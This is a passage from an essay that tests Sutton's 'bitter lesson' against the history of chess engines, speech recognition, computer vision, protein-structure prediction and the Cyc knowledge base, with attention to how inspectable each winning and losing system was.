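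People also still choose the network's inputs. Version 18 added inputs for threatened pieces, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. Threats were already a term in the hand-written evaluation, where they lowered White's score by 0.46 in Sobczyk's position. In the newer versions, people supply the concept and training determines its value in each situation. The two versions gained up to 46 and 44 Elo points respectively over their predecessors, though they also included other improvements. The strongest chess program therefore still benefits from designed structure, although it no longer contains hand-written chess knowledge.

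Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen quotes, suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Chess fits this well. The rules and the logic of minimax are exact, and people still write both by hand. But the value of a rook behind a pawn that might capture something is a matter of degree with many exceptions, and the learned network judges it better than handwritten rules did.

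The chess record also gives some support to the premise that inspectability is a disadvantage. Experts invented the terms in the old Stockfish evaluation, but the project tuned them through test games, at one point running 25,600 a minute on more than 17,000 processor cores. The evaluation was therefore close to a readable learning method, with named terms whose weights came partly from experience, and it still lost to a neural network without named terms. One explanation is that a person had to think of each term before testing could improve it. A method that discovered its own terms and recorded them legibly would not have this limitation, but nobody tested one against the network.

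Some players missed the old evaluation. In the forum discussion *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), one participant said that players can discover interesting patterns by comparing the old evaluation's score with the network's, and that grandmasters he knew found this useful. A readable system can still be used this way even though the network plays better, as long as somebody maintains the code.

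Hand-written evaluation stayed competitive in chess for some seventy years after Shannon's formula and for 23 years after Deep Blue's victory. By the time it was replaced, programs that used it were already far stronger than any human. Stockfish 11's developers estimated that their program, on an ordinary four-core processor, could give the human champion a thousand times as much thinking time and still play on equal terms. This readable version would have been enough for anyone who only needed to beat the best human player. The developers replaced its evaluation because a better one had become fast enough to run on the same processor.

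## Speech recognition and computer vision

Strong chess players can usually explain why they prefer one position to another, and for decades programmers turned such explanations into code. Speech recognition and computer vision, Sutton's two remaining examples, depend on skills that people have but cannot describe. Hardly anyone can explain how they hear the difference between "till" and "tell", or how they recognise a dog. Researchers in both fields still supplied knowledge by hand for decades, and learned systems replaced most of it. This history is weaker evidence against inspectable AI than it seems, because the strongest systems still contain some structure that people designed, and some of the hand-made systems that lost were hardly easier to read than the networks that beat them.

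### The speech contest of 1976

In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, proposed a five-year programme on speech, and the US Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, funded it. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, lists the targets. By 1976 a system should accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, using 1,000 words and a highly artificial grammar, and misinterpret fewer than 10 per cent of sentences. Processing could take a few times as long as the speech itself, on a machine that performed 100 million instructions a second. The planners gave the project a "moderate chance of success".

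Hearsay-II, from Carnegie Mellon University, consisted of separate programs that each held one kind of knowledge and wrote their guesses on a shared "blackboard". One program divided the sound into segments, and others proposed syllables, words and phrases. Each guess had a rating and links to the guesses that supported it. If the system could not decide between "till" and "tell" in one place and "rings" and "brings" in another, it could keep all four versions of the sentence until more evidence arrived. It had to keep alternatives because its first guesses included only about 75 per cent of the words spoken, and a correct word ranked on average between fourth and fifth among the about twenty competing for the same stretch of sound. Further programs then used the grammar to predict the missing words and checked each prediction against the recording.

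Harpy, from the same university, used the same grammar but combined nearly all its knowledge into a single network before recognition began. A compiler replaced every word in the grammar with a graph of its possible pronunciations, then applied rules for how neighbouring words run together. The resulting network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. Each path through it was a permitted pronunciation of a permitted sentence, and Harpy looked for the path that best matched the recording. It worked from left to right and dropped any path whose score fell too far below the best one, so it typically had to match only about 3 per cent of the nodes.

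| System | Sentences misinterpreted | Millions of instructions per second of speech | Average number of words that could come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 28 | 33 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 85 | 33 or 46 |
| HWIM (Bolt Beranek and Newman) | 56% | 500 | 196 |
| SDC (System Development Corporation) | 76% | 92 | 105 |

Only Harpy and Hearsay-II used the same task and test data, and Hearsay-II's score comes from 22 sentences spoken by one man. HWIM answered questions about travel, and at a typical point in a sentence it had to choose among about six times as many possible next words as Harpy. Still, Harpy was the only system that clearly met the targets.

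### Did the statistical side win?

According to Sutton, statistical methods won the contest against special methods based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. He says the statistical methods were newer, did much more computation and used hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a sequence of unseen states with probabilities attached.

The programme did produce such a system, Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated at Carnegie Mellon in April 1974. Raj Reddy, who led the group there, compares it in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* with the older Hearsay-I, which relied on separate modules of expert knowledge. Over a range of tasks, Dragon got 51 per cent of sentences wrong and Hearsay-I 69 per cent, but Dragon was five to ten times slower. The comparison fits Sutton's account well, except that Hearsay-I's error fell to 21 per cent on spoken chess moves.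 Its makers had trained it most carefully for that task, and it could use the position on the board to reject nonsense.

But Harpy won in 1976, and its place in Sutton's scheme is less clear. Lowerre (1976) explains in *The Harpy speech recognition system* that he built it by testing which design choices in Hearsay-I and Dragon mattered. He kept Dragon's single network but left out its transition probabilities. Reddy therefore wrote that the systems after Dragon "do not use the Markov Model". Nearly four decades later, Reddy co-wrote *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014), which grouped Harpy with Dragon as a system built from nested hidden Markov processes.

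Harpy searched a network much as Dragon did, and people had written that network's grammar, pronunciations and joining rules. It also did the least computation of the four finalists, about a third as much as Hearsay-II and an eighteenth as much as HWIM. Reddy drew almost the opposite conclusion to Sutton's, describing the project as one of the few in AI where adding knowledge had made a system faster as well as more accurate.

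Sutton's view of search has more support. Erman and colleagues found it difficult to determine exactly why Harpy beat their own system, but they suggested three causes. Harpy was efficient enough to explore more of the alternatives, so it seldom discarded the right sentence early. It also had better rules for the joins between words. And because it took little computing time to run, its makers had tested and tuned it more. The first cause favours a broad, simple search over a selective one guided by expertise, as Sutton would expect, while the second favours hand-written knowledge. Sutton's account of this contest is therefore wrong, though he is right about the decades that followed.

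### From Markov models to today's recognisers

In a hidden Markov model, the unseen states might be the successive sounds of a word. At each instant the current state produces a measurable sound, and the process then stays where it is or moves to another state. Both steps have probabilities that depend only on the current state. For a recording *x* and a path of states *s*, the joint probability is a product:

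P(*x*, *s*) = *a*(*s*₀→*s*₁) × *b*(*s*₁, *x*₁) × *a*(*s*₁→*s*₂) × *b*(*s*₂, *x*₂) × …

Here *a* is the probability of a move between states and *b* is the probability that a state produces the sound observed. Adding up the probabilities of all the paths through a word gives the probability of the recording if someone said that word. The recogniser multiplies this by the probability of the word in its context and picks the word with the highest product.

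Suppose sounds come in only two varieties, A and B. The vowel in "tell" produces A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, while the vowel in "till" produces them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. If the two vowels are equally likely to last for three sounds, the sequence A, A, B scores 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 for "tell" and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 for "till". Based on the sound alone, "tell" is more than four times as likely. But if the previous words make "till" ten times as likely as "tell", then "till" is about twice as likely overall, and the recogniser chooses it.

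People choose the states, and a training procedure sets the probabilities. It starts with rough values, estimates how likely each state is to have produced each moment of a recording, uses those estimates to revise the values, and repeats. Linguists objected that no natural language has so simple a grammar. Huang and colleagues answer that the model only has to approximate language, and that a designer who thinks some fact about the earlier words matters can add a state for it.

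This approach took over in the 1980s. Picone's *Continuous Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models* describes the change as a progression from heuristic algorithms to detailed statistical ones. Until about 2010 the best recognisers combined Markov models with bell curves that described the sounds belonging to each state. The curves used features rather than raw sound, and researchers had refined those features over some thirty years, partly in imitation of human hearing.

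Neural networks then replaced the bell curves. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft reduced the word error rate on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent by using a network to estimate the probabilities of the Markov states. Researchers soon found that such networks did better with a less processed record of the sound, because the refined features left out information that a network could use. This fits Sutton's pattern as clearly as any example in his essay, since the features had helped for decades before they became an obstacle.

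Later systems stopped using Markov states. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, and it turns sound into text without a pronunciation dictionary or a list of phonemes. Newer recognisers are more accurate. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems as of March 2026. The best on short English recordings, Cohere Labs Transcribe, gets an average of 5.42 per cent of words wrong, compared with 7.44 per cent for Whisper Large v3. On longer recordings, the lowest average is 7.32 per cent.

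Harpy's word error rate was 3 per cent, lower than that of modern systems, but its task was easier. Its users could say only 1,011 words, in sentences its grammar allowed. The modern tests include business meetings, earnings calls and speeches in the European Parliament.

Speech recognisers still contain some designed structure. Whisper's network consists mostly of attention, a calculation in which each part of the input takes in information from any other part, in learned proportions. Cohere's recogniser and most of the others near the top of the English ranking use a design called the Conformer, which adds convolution so that the network also detects patterns in neighbouring moments of sound. Srivastav and colleagues report that, among systems that produce text in a similar way, Conformer systems were on average 3.77 times as fast as those built on Whisper. The systems also differ in their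 training data, so convolution may not explain the Conformer systems' lower error rates, but it has not kept them from ranking near the top.

### Hand-made features and AlexNet

Computer vision had its own hand-made features. The best known is SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, which David Lowe published in 1999. A SIFT program finds distinctive points in an image, such as corners and blobs, and records the scale and main direction of each. Around each point it places a 4 by 4 grid of squares, aligned with that direction, and measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each square. This gives 128 numbers per point (4 × 4 × 8), which stay almost the same if someone rotates, enlarges or brightens the image. Lowe chose every step for a reason he could state, and each number has a meaning, such as how much the image brightens towards the upper right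 in one square.

The decisive test came in 2012, in an annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had labelled. Entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, and a program made an error if the right category was not among its five best guesses. The winning entries of 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features and had error rates of 28.2 and 25.8 per cent. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet, a convolutional neural network, which had an error rate of 15.3 per cent. The next best team, which used SIFT and similar hand-designed features, had a rate of 26.2 per cent.

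AlexNet had 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on two graphics processors. The winning entry averaged several such networks, some of which had also trained on extra ImageNet pictures, but a single network trained without the extra pictures still had an error rate of only about 18 per cent. Its first layer learned to detect edges and patches of colour, which a human designer might also have chosen, and its later layers learned combinations that nobody had thought to write by hand.

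Sutton says that researchers have discarded SIFT and the other early methods, which is true of object recognition but not of all computer vision. COLMAP, a widely used program that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs, has long relied on SIFT to match points between pictures. SIFT suits this task because the geometry of cameras is exact and the matching requires features that stay the same under rotation and enlargement.

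### Structure that saves data

AlexNet also depended on human design. Its first layer applies 96 small detectors at 55 by 55 positions, and convolution makes each detector use the same weights at every position. The layer therefore has about 35,000 weights. With separate weights at each position it would have about 105 million, and if every detector also covered the whole image, about 44 billion.

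Sharing detectors in this way is an example of an inductive bias, which is anything in a learner's design that makes it favour some conclusions over others before it has seen the data. A correct bias reduces the number of examples the learner needs, because it does not have to learn what the designer already knew, but a wrong bias can prevent it from learning the truth. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (Walton, 2025) gives the example of convolution, which suits photographs because neighbouring pixels usually belong together, but does not suit QR codes, where the colour of one square does not help to predict the next.

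The vision transformer, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced in 2020, drops most of the bias built into convolutional networks. It cuts a picture into patches, typically 16 pixels square, and treats them like the words of a sentence. Attention lets every patch draw on every other from the first layer, and the network has to learn which patches are neighbours. It keeps a little of convolution's structure, since it applies the same weights to every patch.

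Dosovitskiy's team trained this transformer design on picture collections of different sizes and measured how often its first guess was correct on ImageNet. The large version reached 76.5 per cent after training on 1.3 million pictures, which was worse than a smaller transformer and good convolutional networks. It reached 85.2 per cent with 14 million pictures and 87.1 per cent with 300 million. The team also used parts of the largest collection to train transformers and convolutional networks that needed similar amounts of computation. The convolutional networks did much better with 9 million pictures, but the transformers were ahead with 90 million or more. The largest transformer scored 88.6 per cent. A very large convolutional network trained on the same 300 million pictures had scored 87.5 per cent with about four times as much computation. The best convolutional network of the time,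 which used a different training method, had reached about 88.5 per cent.

Later experiments made the crossover less sharp. Within months, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook had trained a transformer to 81.8 per cent accuracy using only ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures. They randomly cropped, recoloured and blended the pictures during training to give the network many variants of each one. The choice of alterations relies on human knowledge, for example that a cropped photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Walton and his colleagues instead added a small amount of convolution before the attention layers, and reached 98 per cent on a standard set of small images with only 50,000 training examples.

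At the other extreme, Samuel Smith and colleagues at DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion pictures in 2023. With a similar amount of computation, their networks matched the vision transformers at 90.4 per cent accuracy. Convolution lost its advantage as the data grew, but it did not hold the networks back. Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge eventually inhibits progress therefore does not hold for convolution, at least up to four billion pictures.

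### Does symmetry still pay at large scale?

Force-field networks have built-in rotation symmetry, which remained an advantage as the networks grew. This is a stricter case than convolution because the symmetry is exact. In 2024, Johann Brehmer and colleagues at Qualcomm tested the same idea on the problem of predicting how simulated rigid objects move and collide. They compared an ordinary transformer with one whose predictions must rotate with the scene.

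The symmetric network learned more from a small number of examples. The ordinary one could close this gap if the researchers trained it for long enough on randomly rotated copies of the examples. But the symmetric network was better when both used the same amount of computation, at every amount the researchers tried. So the ordinary network needed extra computation to learn a fact that people could have built in.

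In 2025, by contrast, Tobias Kreiman and colleagues at Berkeley found that an unmodified transformer predicted energies and forces about as accurately as a leading symmetric network trained with the same amount of computation. They trained it on the positions of atoms in a very large collection of molecular calculations, without building in rotation symmetry or specifying which atoms were close together. It also learned to give less weight to distant atoms, which designers of such networks usually impose by hand. The two experiments used different tasks and different symmetric networks for comparison, so neither refutes the other. The advantage of symmetry probably depends on how efficiently a particular design runs on current chips as well as on how much data there is.

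Building in symmetry has another benefit that a comparison of errors does not measure. It guarantees that the predicted forces rotate with the molecule, for every molecule. Someone who trains an ordinary network on rotated copies can only test this property on examples. The guarantee does not explain how the network arrives at its forces, but it lets us predict one aspect of the network's behaviour for any new molecule.

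### Protein structure

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and predicting the shape from the chain was an open problem for half a century. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 solved much of it. Its median error for a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry in that year's contest. The training data included only about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined.

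AlphaFold 2 contained a lot of specialised geometry. It gave each amino acid its own position and orientation in space, and used a form of attention whose results stay the same when the whole protein is rotated. Another part of the network compared amino acids three at a time, because if A is near B and B is near C, then A cannot be far from C. People did not write any of the folds by hand, so in this report's terms AlphaFold 2 had a designed structure with learned contents.

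AlphaFold 3, from 2024, removed much of the geometry built into AlphaFold 2. Its last stage starts with a random cloud of atoms and repeatedly adjusts their coordinates with a fairly standard transformer. This stage has no built-in rotation symmetry, so the developers rotated the training examples at random. While working on AlphaFold 2, they had noticed that they could remove most of the complexity in its final stage with only a modest loss of accuracy. The simpler design also made it easier to include DNA, drugs and other molecules that are not chains of amino acids.

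The change had drawbacks. AlphaFold 3 sometimes produces the mirror image of part of a molecule (4.4 per cent of cases on one test set), and it can predict ordered structures for stretches of protein that have none. AlphaFold 2 largely avoided mirrored amino acids because it assembled proteins from rigid pieces of known shape.

In 2025 researchers at Apple went further with SimpleFold, which uses ordinary transformer layers throughout and drops the comparison of triples. It came close to AlphaFold 2 on standard tests. But nearly all of the roughly nine million structures it trained on were predictions by earlier systems such as AlphaFold 2, so the specialised geometry that SimpleFold leaves out still helped to produce most of its training data. Stockfish's neural network had learned in a similar way from the searches of an older program.

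### Brooks and Welling

That example supports Rodney Brooks's argument in *A Better Lesson*, a reply to Sutton that appeared within a week of the essay. Brooks argues that successful systems still depend on human ingenuity, which has moved into the choice of network, the training procedure, and the collection and labelling of data. He calls it "sleight of hand" to say that people are no longer involved. Similarly, the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore* reports that Alexei Efros, a leading vision researcher, calls data the "unsung hero" of AI and compares the field to the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers take credit for a meal made from the villagers' vegetables.

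Brooks was right about where much of the work went, since Touvron's altered photographs and AlphaFold 3's rotated molecules both supply human knowledge through data. But later results count against two of his specific claims. He expected that making a network learn for itself that objects can appear anywhere would increase the computation needed by "many orders of magnitude", yet the vision transformer, which has to learn most of this, took less computation to train than convolutional networks of similar accuracy. He also argued that labeling data builds in knowledge just as much as programming a rule does. In 2025, however, Meta trained the vision network DINOv3 on 1.7 billion images without any labels, and it did very well on a wide range of tasks. People still took and selected the photographs, but nobody encoded what the system should learn from each one.

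Brooks's most vivid example is a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it, which a network classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. He says people would not make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red, and he wanted designers to build in colour constancy, the human ability to see a surface as the same colour in different light. In the experiment he seems to have in mind, however, researchers had calculated where to put the stickers to mislead that particular network. This makes the failure less typical than he implies, although nobody would have found it by reading the weights.

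A commenter on his post suggested encoding knowledge that rules out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones. Rotation symmetry in physics meets that standard, but the refined speech features did not, because they discarded information that turned out to matter. Designers may drop even a correct constraint when a simpler network is easier to build and extend, as AlphaFold 3 shows.

Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, replied to Sutton in April 2019 with the essay *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* He agreed with Sutton about problems where data are plentiful, such as Go, where a program can generate as many games as needed because the rules are known exactly. But he argued that human knowledge has to compensate where data are scarce, and that a self-driving car will always meet situations its training did not cover. Welling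 had a professional interest in the answer. His research included convolutional networks with built-in symmetries, according to TWIML AI, a podcast that interviewed him.

The vision transformer experiments directly support Welling, since convolutional networks did better than transformers when trained on 9 million pictures and worse when trained on 90 million. AlphaFold 2 also fits his view, because it combined elaborate geometry with a small set of known structures. AlphaFold 3 fits less well, because it dropped much of the geometry without having vastly more experimental data. Welling could answer that the random rotations used in training still supplied the knowledge. If so, a system with little data needs human knowledge, but not necessarily in the network's design.

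This difference matters more to anyone who wants an inspectable system than it did to either man. A programmer can read and correct a rule about the colour of stop signs. Putting the same knowledge into a million photographs takes people just as much work, but the knowledge ends up spread over the network's weights.

### How readable were the systems that lost?

Hearsay-II was quite easy to inspect. After a mistake, its makers could look at the blackboard and find where the right word had dropped out. They could also remove one source of knowledge and see what changed. Starting in the middle of a sentence and working outwards had worked well in Hearsay-II, but two other groups found it a bad idea. Erman and colleagues could trace the disagreement to the other groups' use of single words as starting points, where Hearsay-II used more reliable sequences of several words. The method also did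 badly in Hearsay-II when it started from single words.

Engineers understood the speech recognisers of the 1990s and 2000s only in outline. They could say which sound a state stood for and which words the dictionary allowed. But a large system had thousands of states, each with a mixture of bell curves over dozens of measurements, and nobody could explain why a given curve had a particular width. When neural networks replaced those curves, people lost little that they had understood.

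Computer vision had at least one fairly transparent system. In 2005 Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs built a pedestrian detector from histograms of brightness changes, similar to those in SIFT. The detector gave each measurement a single learned weight and summed the results, so Dalal and Triggs could draw the weights as a picture, which showed that it relied mainly on the outlines of the head, shoulders and feet. In 2013 Carl Vondrick and colleagues at MIT found a way to turn features of this type back into images. Many false detections looked absurd in the original photographs but convincingly like the object in the images reconstructed from the features. The fault therefore lay in the hand-designed features, which had discarded the details that would have prevented the errors.

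The system that AlexNet beat in 2012 was hard to interpret, even though its features were designed by hand. It computed SIFT and similar features across each image, summarised their statistics in very long lists of numbers, and averaged the predictions of several classifiers trained on those lists. Lowe could explain any one of SIFT's 128 numbers, but that would not explain why the system had labelled a photograph as a leopard. AlexNet's victory is good evidence that learned features beat hand-made ones, but it cannot be used to estimate how much accuracy is lost by making a system interpretable, because neither system was interpretable.

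The clearest loss of transparency came when developers stopped using pronunciation dictionaries in speech recognisers. If a hospital's older system kept getting a drug's name wrong, the hospital could add one line to the dictionary and know what the line would do. With a recogniser like Whisper, the hospital's engineers can supply the name as a hint or train the network on more recordings, but then they have to test whether the change worked and whether it made anything else worse.

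## Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

Common sense is easier to put into words than sight or hearing. Anyone can say that a horse has one head, or that parents tend to smile when their daughter takes her first step. From 1984 until his death in 2023, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to get such knowledge written down, one logical statement at a time, in a system called Cyc (from "encyclopaedia"). Sutton doesn't mention Cyc in his essay, but nobody has tried harder to build a general intelligence from written knowledge.

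Lenat started Cyc after working on two programs that were supposed to make discoveries on their own. He gave the first, AM, 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered prime numbers, among other things, and then stopped finding interesting concepts. The second, EURISKO, could also revise its own rules, and it designed the fleets with which Lenat won a national spaceship-combat tournament two years running, but it too stopped producing new ideas. Lenat concluded that such programs learn slowly because they contain so little knowledge.

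Lenat saw the same weakness in expert systems, the main commercial form of AI in the 1980s. An expert system applies if-then rules that programmers have extracted from specialists. Dendral, an early example, worked out the structure of molecules using chemists' rules about which bonds are likely to break. Such programs could be very good within their subject but give absurd answers just outside it. Given a description of reddish spots on a rusty car, a medical program might diagnose measles, because no rule restricted measles to living things. In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), Lenat recalled that by about 1983 he had seen almost every branch of AI run into this "brick wall".

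Lenat (2018) writes in *Why AI is only Half the Answer* that he founded Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, and set up a company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994. Hand entry was only meant to be the first stage, which Lenat compared to priming a pump. Once Cyc contained enough knowledge to interpret ordinary text, it would learn by reading, and once it had caught up with human knowledge, it would run experiments.

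### From a first step to a smile

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain Cyc's reasoning with a small example. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Someone first has to put the situation, the question and some common-sense rules into logic. One of the rules is

∀*x* ∀*y*: person(*x*) ∧ parent(*x*, *y*) → loves(*x*, *y*)

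which means that for any *x* and *y*, if *x* is a person and a parent of *y*, then *x* loves *y*. The program assumes that the person is not smiling, combines the rules two at a time, and stops when it reaches a contradiction. In plain English, the justification runs roughly as follows:

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so this person loves the girl.
2. The girl has never walked before, and a first step is a significant accomplishment.
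3. People who see an event know what happened and who did it, so this person knows of the accomplishment.
4. It makes people happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
5. Happy people smile, so this person is smiling.

Cyc records every step of this kind, along with the origin of each rule, and can turn the record into stilted but readable English. None of the rules is strictly true, since some parents don't love their children and some happy people keep a straight face. Nearly everything in Cyc holds only by default, so the system weighs arguments for and against a conclusion and gives priority to the more specific ones. Lenat and Marcus imagine a Spaniard called Fred who lives in Vitoria. He probably speaks Spanish at home because he is a Spaniard, but a more specific rule, that most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, outweighs this. Most people in Vitoria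 actually speak Spanish at home, and an inspector who knew that could see at once which premise was wrong and delete it.

Conclusions drawn from default rules become less reliable as arguments get longer. If each step holds 99 per cent of the time and the exceptions are independent, a hundred-step argument holds only 37 per cent of the time. Cyc's arguments often reached that length. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge the danger and suggest being suspicious of a logical conclusion if hardly anyone has written anything like it.

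### What the project produced

Lenat's team first planned to encode encyclopaedia articles, but soon decided that they needed the knowledge an encyclopaedia leaves out because every reader already has it. Cycorp's staff would take a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and ask how a reader knows whose head is meant. The reader knows that horses have heads and barns don't. The staff would then generalise this as far as they safely could, to the rule that animals have heads, and add that a thing normally has only one head and that two animals do not share one.

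A well-chosen rule could save Cyc's team a lot of work. They would have needed tens of millions of statements like "no moose is a mouse" to cover every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, they gave Cyc the biologists' tree of species and one rule, that two groups share no members unless one contains the other.

Lenat and Marcus put Cyc's total at tens of millions of hand-written assertions and 2,000 person-years of work. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) gives about 30 million assertions and a cost of $200 million. Lenat's forecasts were much more ambitious.

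| Date of forecast | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 1991 | 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, after which Cyc would learn more easily by reading than from its staff | About 1 million assertions in 1995, nearly all entered by hand |
| Late 1990s | A generally intelligent machine by 2020 or 2025 | Cyc did not become one |
| About 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, and all of humanity's knowledge by 2011 | About 30 million by the early 2020s |

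In 2016 Lenat said that Cyc was more or less done, and a new company, Lucid, began to sell it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) described a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors could ask for "patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", an operation to drain fluid from around the heart. The system was supposed to find the patients and explain why it chose each one. Cycorp stayed in business for decades, as few small AI companies have. But it never entered Cyc in the public tests researchers used to compare other systems, and as far as outsiders could tell, its commercial work resembled ordinary expert systems and database search.

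### Why Cyc fell behind

Entering knowledge was slow. Lenat estimated that one rule took about 80 minutes, including the time to elicit it from a person and test it. People are bad at this work because they rarely notice what they take for granted. Early on, Cyc inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it down. Its staff had entered that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

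Exceptions and contexts added to the work. A gym teacher is an exception to the rule that teachers sit down a lot, and a gym teacher with a broken leg is an exception to the exception. There are Jedi in *Star Wars* but not in the real world. Cyc dealt with such conflicts by dividing its knowledge into contexts, about 10,000 of which had names by 2023. This kept contradictions apart, but the staff also had to choose a context for every new statement. In 2010 Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran reported that even a trained person could easily spend several minutes choosing the right one.

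Inference was slow as well. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat at first seemed to regard the search for correct inferences as the main problem. Lenat wanted a logic that could express anything people say, including what one politician hopes another believes, and no known procedure reasons quickly in such a logic. Cycorp therefore wrote special-purpose reasoners. One stored long chains of locations in advance, so that Cyc could look up in a single step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Cyc had 20 such reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Its general theorem prover remained as a last resort until Lenat's team noticed that more than a million queries in a row had timed out, and switched it off.

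Faster computers often help only a little with slow inference. If ten rules could apply at each step, a search that tries all of them needs ten times as much computation to look one step further. Sutton's twenty years of falling computation prices would allow three more steps. The special reasoners helped far more, but people had to design each one, often after asking an expert how to avoid the slow route.

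Sutton expected Cyc to lose for a fourth reason, which is that nobody could turn extra computation into extra knowledge. AlphaZero could use more processors to play more games and learn from them, but Cyc could use them only to draw more conclusions from what its staff had already typed in. A single step of reasoning would yield tens of billions of conclusions. Cyc could work out how many thumbs Lincoln's great-grandmother had, but not that some bicycle tires are white, unless that followed from something already in the system.

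At 2,000 working hours a year, 2,000 person-years spread over 30 million assertions comes to about eight minutes each. That is at best a tenfold improvement on Lenat's 80 minutes, and some of it probably reflects simpler entries. If the price of computation had halved every two years over three decades, it would have fallen by a factor of about 33,000. High labour costs alone would only have delayed Cyc, but they were fatal to the project because its rivals had a source of knowledge that kept getting cheaper.

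Lenat understood this and planned for Cyc to learn by reading, which would have turned computation into knowledge. His project therefore tested both written knowledge itself and whether it could serve as the starting point for a general method. After four decades, written knowledge had not served that purpose.

### Was it underfunded, or misunderstood?

Cyc's funding averaged $5 million a year, which is very little for an attempt to record what everyone knows, so one defence of the project is that it was underfunded. But Lenat and Marcus report that when Cycorp experimented with larger teams, total output generally fell, because the work became less coherent and people spent more time reporting to one another. More money might have helped by paying for better tools, but not simply by paying for more people.

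Another defence is that critics have judged Cyc by the wrong aim. In 1993 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that they were building a shared resource for other programs to use, not testing a hypothesis. The economist Robin Hanson admired the project for this reason. In a post that a commenter quotes in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he took Lenat's lesson to be that "architecture is overrated" and that AI systems learn slowly because they know little. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, and he thought machines would be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing. Instead, language models learned from ordinary writing, and their developers made little use of Cyc. Cycorp had released part of it for free in the early 2000s, but few people used that either, and the company withdrew it in 2017.

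The defence is also hard to reconcile with Lenat's forecasts, which were about machines that learn and think. He may have been less confident than they sound. *Douglas B. Lenat* (Erdem, 2023), an obituary notice, quotes his view that anyone with a 2 to 10 per cent chance of dramatically changing how the world works should take it. At those odds, failure was always the most likely outcome, so it doesn't prove that the attempt was foolish.

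### Combining Cyc with a language model

In the last months of Lenat's life, he and Gary Marcus argued that trustworthy AI would need both language models and systems like Cyc. They proposed that Cyc could check a language model's statements, generate billions of true ones for it to train on, extend the model's reasoning and supply justifications. The model could help translate English into Cyc's logic. They admitted that Cyc was often not broad or fast enough and could not converse nearly as well as ChatGPT.

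Part of their argument now looks weak. They pointed out that hardly anyone writes down that people believe cats can breathe, and inferred that a system trained on text would lack such knowledge. ChatGPT had just had trouble with a similar question, whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. Later models answer most such questions correctly, so models can apparently learn a good deal of unwritten common sense from what people do write.

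Justifications are still needed, and Lenat and Marcus describe a project in which Cyc supplied them. Researchers had a database of patients' genomes and diseases, and statistical analysis found many links between mutations and illnesses, most of them noise. Cyc looked for a chain of causes behind each link. One chain ran from a mutation through a protein and several chemical reactions to early bone loss. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check.

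Using Cyc to check a language model's claim is a good way to test the claim, but it does not show how the model arrived at it. If a model recommends a drug and Cyc then finds a valid argument for the drug, that argument may have nothing to do with why the model recommended it. The argument may be enough for a doctor, but it should not satisfy someone who wants to predict what the model will do in the future.

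Translating English into Cyc's language causes a similar problem. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result looked impressive until they noticed that, in the logic, the date was touching the object. A newer model would probably do better, but the audit trail would still begin only after an opaque system had interpreted the English. Having AI systems write the rules raises the same problem.

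### Do the labels mean anything?

Cyc's designers gave up a lot to make it readable, so it matters how readable it was. John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) argues that people overrate the readability of such systems. His example is a small Bayes net, a diagram of causes with probabilities attached. In it, the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery.

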